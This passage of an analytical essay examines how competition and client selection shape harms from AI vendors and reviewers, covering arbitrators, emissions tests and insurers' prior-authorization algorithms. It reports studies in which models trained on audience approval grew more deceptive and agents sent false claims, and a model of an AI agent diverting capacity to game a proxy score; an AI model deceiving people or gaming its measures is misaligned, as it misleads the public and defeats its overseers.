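| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The largest change is in Qwen's social media posts after text feedback. El and Zou report a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, which is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's posts became more popular while disinformation fell by 14.7 percent with one method and 28.9 percent with the other, so training for popularity does not always make a model less truthful. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts rose for both models.

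The abstract overstates the link between success and harm. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods, and the 6.3 is a margin in win rate, not growth in sales. In the run that produced it, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent, less than the variation between repeated checks. The largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57.1 percent, came from a Qwen model that had gained almost nothing with its audience, so in sales the models that became more misleading were not the ones that won more.

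El and Zou also tested the pitches on human readers, who preferred those of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. When they gave the simulated audience demographic profiles instead of biographies, populism still rose by an average of 19.3 percent and misrepresentation by 18.0 percent. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7 percent.

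The study is only an analogy for winning contracts. Each audience choice went directly into the model's training, whereas a vendor learns from a few awards and renewals, and its staff decide how to respond. No vendor gained or lost market share, so the experiment did not test sorting. The audience was also the group being misled. Real customers might notice invented details and stop buying, as El and Zou acknowledge, but an insurer does not suffer from the denials it buys and has less reason to object. The study does support the narrower claim, relevant to pool shift, that a developer can train a model only on what an audience chose, tell it to be truthful, and still get a less truthful model.

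Some harmful behaviour can also be present before anyone selects for it, and where vendors differ in that behaviour, buyers' choices can change how common it is. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, a 2026 study of AI agents competing in simulated commerce, classified 12.6 percent of 2,583 emails between agents as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. The researchers did nothing to provoke this. More capable agents were neither more nor less likely to send such emails, so a client could not have avoided the problem by buying the most capable agent.

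### When competition favours the harmless

Competition can also favour careful systems. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten AI agents chose content to post, earned points called karma and knew each other's standings. The three agents that picked the least harmful content took the top three places, and the two that picked the most finished last. Nine of the ten would have earned more karma without their harmful picks.

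The agents did not learn to avoid harmful content from being penalised. They picked it 63.3 percent of the time after a post was removed, and 34.5 percent after a clean round. Part of the gap may arise because the agents most inclined to post harmful content also had the most posts removed. A client that kept only the top finishers would still have reduced the harm, without any agent improving. The tournament does not meet the third premise of the argument about vendors, that a vendor can raise its score by treating people worse.

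Two mathematical models from November 2026 examine when good behaviour survives. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that multiply as people deploy them. Serving people slows a family's growth. If the service simply makes people better off, families that serve nobody also benefit from that prosperity, so the helpful family gains no advantage. Helpful behaviour persists only if people direct their support to the systems that helped them and identify those systems accurately enough. Likewise, A's careful work may improve the reputation of automated review in general, which helps B just as much. A gains an advantage only from clients that can tell the two apart and reward A for its care.

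Lo and Zhao add that telling systems apart takes effort, and people who make no effort can share the benefits. An insurer that pays to check its vendors' denials may also improve the vendors' work for its competitors, which gives each insurer a reason to leave the checking to others. In the model, harsh penalties based on poor evaluation can also favour systems that only appear to comply. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) find that selected behaviour comes to match whatever the environment rewards, and that later training on the task alone can undo good conduct. Neither model uses data on vendors, so they are mainly useful for working out what a remedy would have to do.

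### Responsibility without intent

The absence of intent explains how the harm came about, but it doesn't mean that no one was to blame. In the example, the client could see that B refused 15 percent of requests and A refused 10 percent, and that appeals had reversed seven of B's denials and two of A's. Those figures don't prove that B was worse, but they are a good reason to ask a doctor to read B's 150 refusals. A competent doctor would have found about 70 wrongful ones.

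Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should judge the use of AI by objective standards such as reasonable care. AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so a law that depends on intent might leave nobody liable for what the programs do. Ayres and Balkin would have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold people responsible for negligently using a badly trained program, and would not let anyone reduce their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. On this view, an insurer that owes patients a careful review by a nurse owes them the same care when it buys the review from B.

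Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation and copyright, not procurement, but they say the law should regulate even the choice to use AI at all. That reasoning extends easily to the choice of vendor. Reasonable care would also depend on what a client could know. The first insurer to hire B may have had no appeal figures, and a small employer can't be expected to run a clinical or statistical audit. No single client raised the market average from 45 to 57.5, but each client that chose B caused about 50 more wrongful denials per 1,000 requests than if it had chosen A. A client that ignored the warning signs can't blame the market for those denials.

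State laws differ on whether intent matters. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, though this prohibition exempts insurers and federally insured financial institutions. According to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, a worse result for one group is not enough by itself to show intent. An employer that chose a hiring vendor on cost and unknowingly screened out one group would therefore have a strong defence under this provision, though not necessarily under other laws.

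Colorado's original AI law of 2024 came closer to the standard that Ayres and Balkin propose. It required reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and notice to the attorney general of "known or reasonably foreseeable" cases (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). The state replaced it in May 2026, before those duties took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and applies the state's existing anti-discrimination laws to automated decisions from January 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026). It also stops developers and the organisations that use their systems from shifting responsibility for discrimination claims by contract (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). But these provisions concern discrimination, so a vendor like B that wrongly refused patients from every group at the same rate could comply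 with all of them.

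## Whose interests competition serves: arbitrators, smog tests and AI models

If the law doesn't stop a vendor like B, competition might. Customers usually leave suppliers that serve them badly, and the same pressure could improve AI systems even if every vendor has aims of its own. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user who can draw on several misaligned models may do nearly as well as with one perfectly aligned model, as long as the vendors' biases offset one another.

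### Biases that cancel out

Their example is a doctor who consults AI models from drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover, but it also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are two companies, Alder and Birch, with one drug each. Half of the patients do better on Alder's drug and half on Birch's. The doctor cares only about patients, and scores the better drug at 70 points and the worse one at 60. Each company scores outcomes as the doctor does, but adds 20 points whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. With these made-up numbers, the average scores per patient are:

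| | Alder's drug for everyone | The better drug for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 65 | 70 |
| Alder | 85 | 80 |
| Birch | 65 | 80 |
| Average of the two companies | 75 | 80 |

Alder prefers the outcome that is worse for patients. But the companies' average is 10 points above the doctor's score in both columns, so both give the same ranking of the outcomes.

This is the convex-hull condition. The convex hull of a set of objectives contains every weighted average of them. The condition holds if some weighted average of the vendors' objectives, plus a constant, comes close to the user's own objective:

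|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε, for every action a and every state of the world y

Here u is the user's objective, U₁ to U_k are the vendors' objectives, and the weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1. For Alder and Birch, both weights are one half, c is −10 and the error ε is zero.

One version of the game resembles procurement. Each vendor commits to a model, and the user evaluates all of them and then works only with the best. Suppose Alder's model recommends Alder's drug to everyone, and Birch's model recommends Birch's. The doctor gets 65 points from either and picks Alder's. Birch has a reason to offer honest advice, because the doctor would then choose Birch's model and Birch's score would rise from 65 to 80. Alder would lose 5 points if the doctor got honest advice, but the doctor needs only one vendor to offer it.

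The general proof works the same way. In an equilibrium, no vendor can gain by changing only its own model. If the user were doing worse than with a perfectly aligned model, any vendor could win the user by offering such a model. Since no vendor gains by doing so, each must score the current outcome at least as high as the aligned one, and so must the weighted average of their scores. That average stays within ε of the user's own score, so the user can fall short of the aligned result by at most 2ε. This bound holds even if nobody knows the weights.

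The result depends on the biases differing. If some patients need no drug, Alder and Birch both lean towards prescribing one, and their average favours a prescription by 10 points more than the doctor does. Likewise, if every screening vendor earns a share of the savings, every weighted average of their aims leans towards refusal.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a weighted average of imperfect vendors is likely to match a user's values closely. They had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its scores as the user's values. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 reworded prompts, each standing in for an imperfect vendor. A weighted average of the vendors' scores came substantially closer to the user's scores than the best single vendor did. Tests with people's film ratings and with opinion polls gave similar results. But because the user's and vendors'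 scores in the ethics test all came from one model, the test could not detect a bias they shared.

The vendors in the game also have unusual motives. They earn no fee, and they care what the doctor prescribes even if the doctor is using a competitor's model. That is why Birch offers honest advice. A screening vendor that loses a contract has little reason to care how the winner treats patients, but wanting the contract may give it an even stronger reason to please the client.

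### The theorem protects whoever chooses

Patients do well in this example because the doctor who chooses the model cares about them. When an insurer chooses, the theorem implies that competition will serve the insurer's aims, whatever they are.

In the earlier example of two screening vendors, B saves the insurer $45,000 more than A but leaves 45 more patients without treatment. An insurer that counts each untreated patient as a loss of h dollars prefers A only if h is above $1,000. If h is between zero and $1,000, the insurer cares somewhat about patients but still picks B. If h is zero, the perfectly aligned vendor in the theorem refuses every request it can refuse without cost to the insurer. Competition would then bring the insurer close to its ideal and leave patients worse off.

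The theorem also assumes that users can work out how well each model would serve them. But the insurer's pilot leaves out most of the harm, so even an insurer with a high h may choose B.

In a follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider many users with different aims. They show that every user can do nearly as well as with an aligned model if vendors tailor a model to each user and a version of the convex-hull condition holds. If each vendor must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail under the same condition. A vendor may withhold useful information from all users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. An insurer that cares about its patients might therefore do better with a model tailored to its own aims than with one sold to the whole industry. But the users in this paper are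 still the parties who choose a model, and patients do not choose one.

### Arbitrators and the side that knows them

Brokerage contracts in the United States almost always require disputes to go to arbitration, in which a private judge called an arbitrator makes a binding decision. Customers and brokerage firms choose the arbitrators together, but firms know the candidates better. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examines 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019.

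The industry's regulator, FINRA, draws up a random list of candidates, typically ten for each seat. The customer and the firm each strike some names and rank the others, and the remaining candidate with the best combined rank gets the case. Since 2007, each side has been able to strike only four names from a list of ten. Arbitrators earn a fee only for the cases they hear.

Awards depend heavily on who hears the case. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000. This estimate adjusts for the type of case and for statistical noise, which is considerable. When Egan and colleagues added the arbitrator's identity to the facts of the case, the share of variation they could explain rose from 19 to 55 percent, but it rose to 37 percent even when they shuffled arbitrators among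 cases at random.

Egan and colleagues had the full random lists for 536 cases, so they could compare candidates for the same case. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average awards. Leaning towards the industry should not have helped an arbitrator get chosen if both sides had known the candidates equally well. Customers with a lawyer who specialised in arbitration got arbitrators whose awards were 8 percentage points higher than those of arbitrators in cases where the customer had no lawyer. The firms' advantage fell by more than half when the 2007 rule limited how many names each side could strike.

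The customer's lack of information lowers awards, but competition between arbitrators is fair when both sides are informed. Suppose five arbitrators would award 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of a claim, and each side strikes two. If both sides know this, the firm strikes the two highest, the customer strikes the two lowest, and the arbitrator who awards 50 percent gets the case. The others can win work only by moving towards the middle. Earlier research on disputes between employers and unions, who both know the arbitrators well, found arbitrators to be largely interchangeable.

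If the customer strikes names at random, the firm still strikes the arbitrators at 60 and 70, so the case goes to one of the other three and the average award falls to 40 percent. This drop is sorting, because no arbitrator has changed. But the arbitrator at 60 never gets any work, and may start awarding 45 instead. The firm then strikes the arbitrators at 50 and 70, and the average falls to about 38 percent. This further drop is pool shift, and it also hurts a customer who knows all the candidates. That customer would strike the arbitrators at 30 and 40 and get the one at 45, instead of the one at 50 they would have got from the original pool.

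To measure the two effects, Egan and colleagues modelled the arbitrators' decisions. An arbitrator believes that b is the fair award but can commit to awarding a instead. The arbitrator's expected payoff is

Γ(a) × (fee − θ|a − b|)

where Γ(a) is the chance of getting the case and θ measures how much the arbitrator dislikes departing from a fair award. Firms strike the most generous candidates, so Γ(a) falls as a rises, and arbitrators have a reason to award less than they think is fair. Egan and colleagues set the fee at $1,200 a case. They chose θ to match the rise in awards of about 5 percentage points after the 2007 rule change. With these figures, an arbitrator would lower an award by one percentage point for an extra $100.

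Customers currently receive an average of 53 percent of what they claim. In the model, they would receive 61 percent if arbitrators were assigned at random, a difference of about $60,000 per case. Sorting accounts for 4.5 of those 8 points and pool shift for the other 3.5. If customers knew as much as firms, the average award would be about 60 percent, and awards would vary less than under random assignment.

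Egan and colleagues used the model to predict the effect of several reforms:

| Change to the current system | Effect on the average award, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neither side has a say | +8 |
| Double the arbitrators' fee | −6 |
| Cut the fee by a quarter | about +1 |
| Each side strikes six names instead of four | −6 |
| Lists of 15 names instead of 10 | +3.7 |
| Arbitrators stop caring about future work, but the parties still strike names | about +1 |

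FINRA had considered raising arbitrators' fees to help customers. Higher fees would give arbitrators more reason to move towards the middle if both sides could judge them, but more reason to please firms when only firms can. Doubling the fee would then cost customers about $45,000 per case. Raising a screening vendor's flat fee could backfire in the same way, because a more valuable contract gives the vendor more reason to produce whatever the client measures.

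The last row of the table suggests that removing the vendors' motive to compete would not be enough either. Arbitrators with no interest in future work would award what they thought was fair, but firms could still pick the least generous ones. Awards would rise by only about 1 point, probably because a more varied pool lets firms gain more by choosing.

The evidence for sorting is stronger than the evidence for pool shift. Random lists let Egan and colleagues observe sorting fairly directly, but they can't detect a lean that all arbitrators share by comparing arbitrators with one another, so the 3.5 points depend on their model. They reached similar conclusions when they set the fee relative to θ 50% lower and 50% higher. The model also assumes that customers know nothing about the candidates, which is too strong if specialist lawyers can find better candidates.

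Patients have even less say over a screening vendor than these customers have over an arbitrator, because they see no list of vendors and can't strike any names. But an insurer's vendor also has to satisfy doctors and regulators, who have no counterpart in the arbitration model. The dollar figures therefore don't carry over to health insurance, but they show that sorting and pool shift can both be large in a real market.

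### Smog tests and the drivers who pay for them

Drivers in New York State choose which private station tests their car's emissions. A driver benefits if the station passes a polluting car, but the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice of station. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 to find out whether competition made stations more lenient.

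The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. They earned the same fee whether a car passed or failed, and a failure could even bring in some repair work. But drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Stations therefore had a reason to be lenient even though the test fee did not reward it. Similarly, a screening vendor on a flat fee may tighten its review to keep a client.

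Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each station, or about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates for similar cars, taking account of make, model, age, mileage, year and neighbourhood. Each additional station nearby went with a higher pass rate:

| Stations or cars | Change in pass rate per extra station nearby, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All stations | +0.09 |
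| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Newer cars | about 0 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |

About 7 percent of cars fail, so one extra competitor seems to let roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail pass instead. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no station had had a competitor so close.

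The differences between the rows help to explain the result. A mechanic can make a faulty car pass by erasing the fault codes in its computer. This leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete, and the rules allowed two incomplete checks in older cars but only one in cars from 2001 onwards. Competition raised pass rates only for the older cars, where cheating was easier. It had no clear effect for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. Pass rates also did not rise with nearby competition at fleet stations, which test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. If stations in busy areas were simply learning tricks from one another, fleet stations should have become more lenient too.

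The study still doesn't prove that competition caused the leniency. Stations choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues say their results are not definitively causal. They also inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it. They mainly compared stations in areas with more and less competition, so they can't say how much of the leniency came from stations becoming more lenient and how much from lenient stations opening or surviving where competition was stronger. In the terms used for vendors, the study does not separate pool shift from sorting.

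Evidence from Sweden supports the view that competition causes leniency. In *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, Habte and Holm (2022) studied 22.5 million car inspections from 2010 to 2015, in a market that the authorities had designed to discourage leniency. They used a statistical method meant to correct for stations choosing where to open, and still found more leniency in highly competitive markets.

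Competition served the drivers in both countries because they were the customers. It can likewise serve bond issuers, who pay the agencies that rate their bonds. A screening vendor's customer is the insurer, so the same pressure to please the customer would make the vendor stricter with patients.

### Evidence that competition deters misconduct

Competition often seems to make companies behave better. In *Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied federal enforcement records from 2000 to 2018 for 8,427 US firms and found that firms under greater competitive threat were less likely to break the law and paid lower penalties. They measured competition by how closely a firm's description of its products matched the changes in its rivals' descriptions. Misconduct also fell in industries where large tariff cuts suddenly exposed firms to foreign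 competitors, according to *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier version of the study. Chen and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation.

Their explanation is that misconduct hurts a firm more when people can easily go elsewhere. After violations that harmed consumers, sales grew more slowly, especially in competitive markets. After violations that harmed employees, more workers left and productivity fell. Investors also demanded higher returns from offenders in competitive markets. In most of these cases, the victims were customers, workers or investors who could leave.

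Environmental violations are harder to reconcile with the argument that only the firm's own customers get this protection. Pollution may harm people who live near a factory and never buy anything from it. Yet sales growth fell after these violations too, and fell more in competitive markets. Chen and colleagues suggest that customers object to the pollution on principle and can more easily act on that objection when they have alternatives. An insurer could likewise lose members who read about wrongful denials that affected other people.

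But this would require people to find out, and the study covers only violations that led to an official case. A wrongful denial that nobody appeals rarely leads to one. The study also excludes financial firms, including insurers and banks.

Competition may deter misconduct that outsiders can see while encouraging firms to hide problems that outsiders can't. *Product Differentiation Benchmarking and Corporate Fraud* examined settled cases brought by the US securities regulator and fraud lawsuits by groups of investors. A one standard deviation increase in the similarity of a firm's products to its competitors' was associated with 14.8 to 23.7 percent fewer such cases. But Li and Zhan (2019), in *Product Market Threats and Stock Crash Risk*, found that firms facing more competitive threats were more prone to sudden falls in their share price. They argued that pressure from competitors makes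 managers hold back bad news until it all comes out at once.

The most relevant study for procurement, *Do Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct?* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2025), found that suppliers' misconduct fell significantly after they gained a major corporate customer. The effect was stronger when the customer put more pressure on suppliers to avoid misconduct, and major customers seem to have dropped suppliers after serious violations. So a powerful client can improve a vendor's behaviour if the client is worried about the misconduct. An insurer might well drop a vendor that leaked patients' records, since the scandal would hurt the insurer too, but a vendor that quietly refuses too many scans may cause the insurer no trouble.

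### When misalignment costs the owner money

Market prices can also restrain an AI system, but only when its misbehaviour is expensive for the firm that uses it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent can use the capacity for productive work or divert some of it to raise a proxy score, for example by passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The agent chooses the diverted amount b to maximise

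m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where A is the total capacity, Π is the firm's profit from productive work, and f is the proxy score. The factor m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy.

Diversion leaves firms with less useful AI, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Since the agent also values profit, this gives it less reason to divert more AI. The effect is weaker if diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, because the loss would reduce profits but not the proxy score.

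In Pinter's model, the firm's owner loses profit when the agent diverts capacity and gains nothing from the proxy score. An insurer, by contrast, often profits from a wrongful denial that stands. Denying the claim then raises both profit and the proxy score, so the trade-off that restrains Pinter's agent disappears. It would return only if the denial later cost the insurer more than it saved.

### When competition protects decision subjects

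Competition protects decision subjects most directly when they choose the vendor and know enough to choose well. The brokerage customers took part in choosing their arbitrators but lacked the information to choose well, and they still received about 8 percentage points less. Information alone doesn't help much either, because a patient who knew that B wrongly refused 7 percent of requests could do nothing about it if the insurer had already hired B.

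The number of informed customers also matters. A single well-informed brokerage customer could avoid the worst arbitrators on the list, but the whole pool would still be biased towards the industry unless customers in general became informed. Each customer who learns about arbitrators therefore helps the others a little, but isn't rewarded for that help, so too few may do so.

Where the client chooses, competition can still protect decision subjects if enough of their losses reach the client. Decision subjects can pass on some of those losses by leaving. In New York, a driver who leaves takes years of profitable repair work to another station. When a patient leaves an insurer, the insurer loses a premium but avoids future medical bills. If the patient is very sick, the insurer may be better off, unless it receives extra payments for covering sick people. The threat of leaving therefore works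 best for healthy members, who need few treatments and are less likely to experience a wrongful denial.

The client can also end up paying for these losses later. Suppose that each of B's 45 additional untreated patients has a 5 percent chance of needing a $30,000 hospital stay because of the refusal. The expected cost of $1,500 per patient exceeds the $1,000 saved, which makes A the cheaper vendor by $22,500. But if half of the patients have moved to another insurer by the time they fall ill, the client's expected cost is only $750 per patient, and B is again cheaper, by $11,250.

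An insurer that pays all of those hospital bills may still renew B's contract if the bills arrive two years later and come out of a different department's budget.

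## Health insurers and the companies that review care for them

Vendors A and B have real counterparts in the companies that review care for US health insurers. Advance review was rare until the 1980s. In 1983, 14 percent of employee health plans required approval before a hospital stay, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In the late 1980s, reviewers of expensive cases mostly negotiated with doctors and refused perhaps 1 or 2 percent of requests. In 2022, Medicare Advantage insurers received 46 million requests and refused about 7.4 percent of them in full or in part.

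These insurers receive a fixed payment per member, so a single coverage decision can be worth a lot of money to them. In 2023, traditional Medicare, which the government runs, paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in a rehabilitation facility and $43,000 in a long-term acute care hospital, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorization, though its WISeR pilot now pays AI vendors a share of the spending they prevent.

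Reviewing care is expensive too. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing one denial can cost a few hundred dollars. Specialised requests also need cardiologists, cancer doctors and radiologists to judge them, and someone has to keep the guidelines up to date. An outside company can spread those costs over many insurers. Insurers justify the reviews by citing studies in which 20 to 45 percent of some treatments were wasteful or ineffective.

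EviCore formed in 2014 when two smaller companies merged. It now works for more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. The insurer Cigna took it over in 2018, so one of EviCore's clients is also its owner.

### The score and the dial

EviCore's algorithm uses the data that a doctor's office enters to estimate a request's chance of approval, such as 75 or 95 percent. If the estimate is high enough, the algorithm approves the request. Otherwise nurses and doctors compare the request with EviCore's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

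Requests that score below a review threshold go to these reviewers. EviCore can adjust the threshold, which is why some insiders call the system "the dial." Five former employees described the adjustment to ProPublica and its partner, the news service Capitol Forum. EviCore can send every request below 95 percent to review if it wants more denials, or only those below 75 percent if it wants fewer.

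In a made-up example, doctors request 1,000 scans at $1,000 each, and 100 are unneeded. Of the requests, 600 score 95 percent or more, 300 score between 75 and 95 percent, and 100 score below 75 percent. Each of the two lower-scoring groups includes 50 of the unneeded scans. Reviewers refuse 90 percent of the unneeded scans they see and 4 percent of the needed ones.

| Requests sent to review | Number reviewed | Unneeded scans refused | Needed scans refused | Denial rate | Savings |
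|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | 100 | 45 | 2 | 4.7% | $47,000 |
| Below 95% | 400 | 90 | 12 | 10.2% | $102,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 36 | 12.6% | $126,000 |

Moving the threshold from 75 to 95 percent more than doubles the denial rate, even though the algorithm still can't deny anything itself. Most of the extra denials are correct, which fits a former account executive's remark that human reviewers can catch a grey area the algorithm misses. Sending everything to review catches no more waste but adds 24 wrongful denials, and the savings figure still rises by $24,000.

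This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If rᵢ is the chance that reviewers would refuse request i, the expected number of denials at threshold t is

D(t) = Σ rᵢ, over all requests that score below t

Raising t adds requests to the sum and never removes any, so denials can't fall unless reviewers become more lenient as they get busier. Neither the formula nor the score shows how many of the added denials are wrongful. The score estimates whether a request will be approved, and a patient may need a scan that reviewers tend to refuse.

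The cost of review limits how many extra reviews a vendor will add, but perhaps not by much. Gail Miller, a physician who worked at EviCore for nine months, had to decide at least 15 cases an hour. At that pace, one doctor could finish the 300 extra reviews in the example in 20 hours, and those reviews would save the insurer $55,000.

Two insurers found similar effects when they tested their own approval models. In early 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee learned that an "auto authorization" model had made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the minutes, denials rose because of evidence against treatment that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should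 deny. In 2022, CVS gave low priority to a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the change would lose the company too much in savings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found these records among more than 280,000 pages of company documents.

### Who turns the dial

Some evidence from EviCore supports each of the three explanations. A former employee who worked with data said Aetna and Cigna had requested "high touch" plans, which send more cases to clinical review and so produce more denials. Such requests are close to instruction, although a former sales executive said insurers never explicitly demanded denials and instead asked about "controlling the spend". Aetna did not directly answer ProPublica's question about such plans, but said it never automates denials based on medical necessity. Cigna did not respond to questions about them.

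Insurers can also ask EviCore to be more lenient when doctors or employers complain about high rejection rates, and EviCore then adjusts the algorithm to approve more requests. Complaints can therefore protect patients, at least when they come from people who matter to the insurer.

Under its risk contracts, EviCore pays the claims and keeps what is left of the budget, which suggests a financial incentive to deny care. A former executive said the company "really made your money" on these contracts, with far higher margins than on others. But nobody has published denial rates for similar patients under EviCore's flat-fee and risk contracts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

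The evidence for selection is that EviCore sometimes adjusted the algorithm without its clients' knowledge. Several former employees said it did so when it wasn't saving insurers enough to show that EviCore was worth paying for. One of them, who worked in technology, described pressure from business leaders to show an impact strong enough "to justify the contracts with clients". This is a case of pool shift because no client had asked for the changes and the motive would also apply under a flat fee.

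EviCore's sales pitch shows how demanding that test could be. The company promises insurers a 3-to-1 return, meaning they will spend three dollars less on medical care and other costs for every dollar they spend on EviCore. An insurer that pays $300,000 for review of $10 million worth of scans would expect to save $900,000, or 9 percent, whether or not that much of the spending is wasteful. EviCore's salespeople have also boasted of a 15 percent increase in denials.

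The evidence for pool shift comes mostly from anonymous former employees. Dated records showing that thresholds rose before renewals would make it much stronger. There is less evidence of sorting. ProPublica describes what EviCore did to keep clients, but does not report that any insurer left a more lenient reviewer to hire EviCore.

Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that the company uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care and reduce the administrative burden on providers". It said the savings come naturally from better care and less waste, and that the teams who develop algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. EviCore also said that it bases decisions solely on its guidelines and interprets them the same way for every client. All of this could be true while the dial raises denials, because if two clients have the same guidelines and impartial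 reviewers, the one with the higher threshold will still have more requests reviewed and refused.

A 2018 federal audit found that EviCore's outdated cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients, and the company retrained its staff. In 2024, Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000 after finding more than 77 violations in 196 files. The state found no problems at Carelon, the second-largest company in the business.

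It can be hard to tell whether a particular denial was wrongful. EviCore twice refused a heart catheter examination for John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder in Ohio, and later approved a stress test, which costs about a tenth as much. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. Three of the four heart specialists ProPublica consulted thought the catheter examination was appropriate, and the fourth would have chosen the stress test.

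### Requests that doctors stop making

In 2019, EviCore met with Vermont's Medicaid programme, which had hired it to review heart and radiology scans. EviCore's slides showed how denials had lowered spending on heart imaging. The quarterly denial rate had varied between 6.1 percent and almost 15 percent.

Requests for radiology scans had also fallen 16 percent, to 3,629, and requests for heart scans had fallen 38 percent in a little over a year. An EviCore executive has called this the "sentinel effect," in which doctors make fewer inappropriate requests when they know someone is watching, and compared it to a sheriff coming to town. Cigna says doctors order less because they have learned about the latest evidence. Doctors told ProPublica that fighting companies like EviCore is so frustrating that they give up on legitimate requests too.

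The Vermont figures can't show who is right, because nobody assessed whether the scans that doctors didn't request were needed. A fall of 16 percent to 3,629 means about 690 fewer radiology requests. Patients lost nothing if all of those scans would have been useless, but if a third were needed, about 230 patients went without. Those patients aren't counted in a denial rate and have no denial to appeal. A vendor can even report fewer denials because doctors have stopped requesting the treatments it usually refuses.

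Vermont said that it did not believe EviCore's recommendations were unfair or unsound and that denying care was never the goal. It later ended the contract because its Medicaid programme stopped requiring prior authorization for these scans.

### A clinician's signature on every denial

Several states have responded to AI in insurance by requiring a person to make each denial. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars algorithms from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a licensed clinician to make that decision. It covers insurers that work through an outside vendor as well as those that run their own software. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of an adverse decision. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually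 and use independent judgement.

Cigna's PxDx system shows why Arizona's wording matters. Cigna built PxDx in-house to check bills for care that patients had already received. The system compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, PxDx flags the claim for denial and a Cigna doctor signs the denial. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica and Capitol Forum that they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said signing 50 took 10 seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims using PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

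Requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing here. Requiring a doctor to read each file would have made PxDx much more expensive to run, but it would have had far less effect on EviCore's dial, because EviCore's doctors already decide each denial. In the example, doctors could read all 400 files carefully and still refuse more than twice as many scans as they would at the lower threshold.

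Before SB 1120 took effect, Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said that arbitrarily raising or lowering the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standards, though he was troubled by contracts that reward fewer approvals. A regulator might now argue that the algorithm "delays" care when it sends a routine request to a reviewer, but that reading would threaten any system that approves easy cases automatically and leaves the rest to people. A rule to limit these adjustments would have to cover how a company sets the threshold for review and why it changes it.

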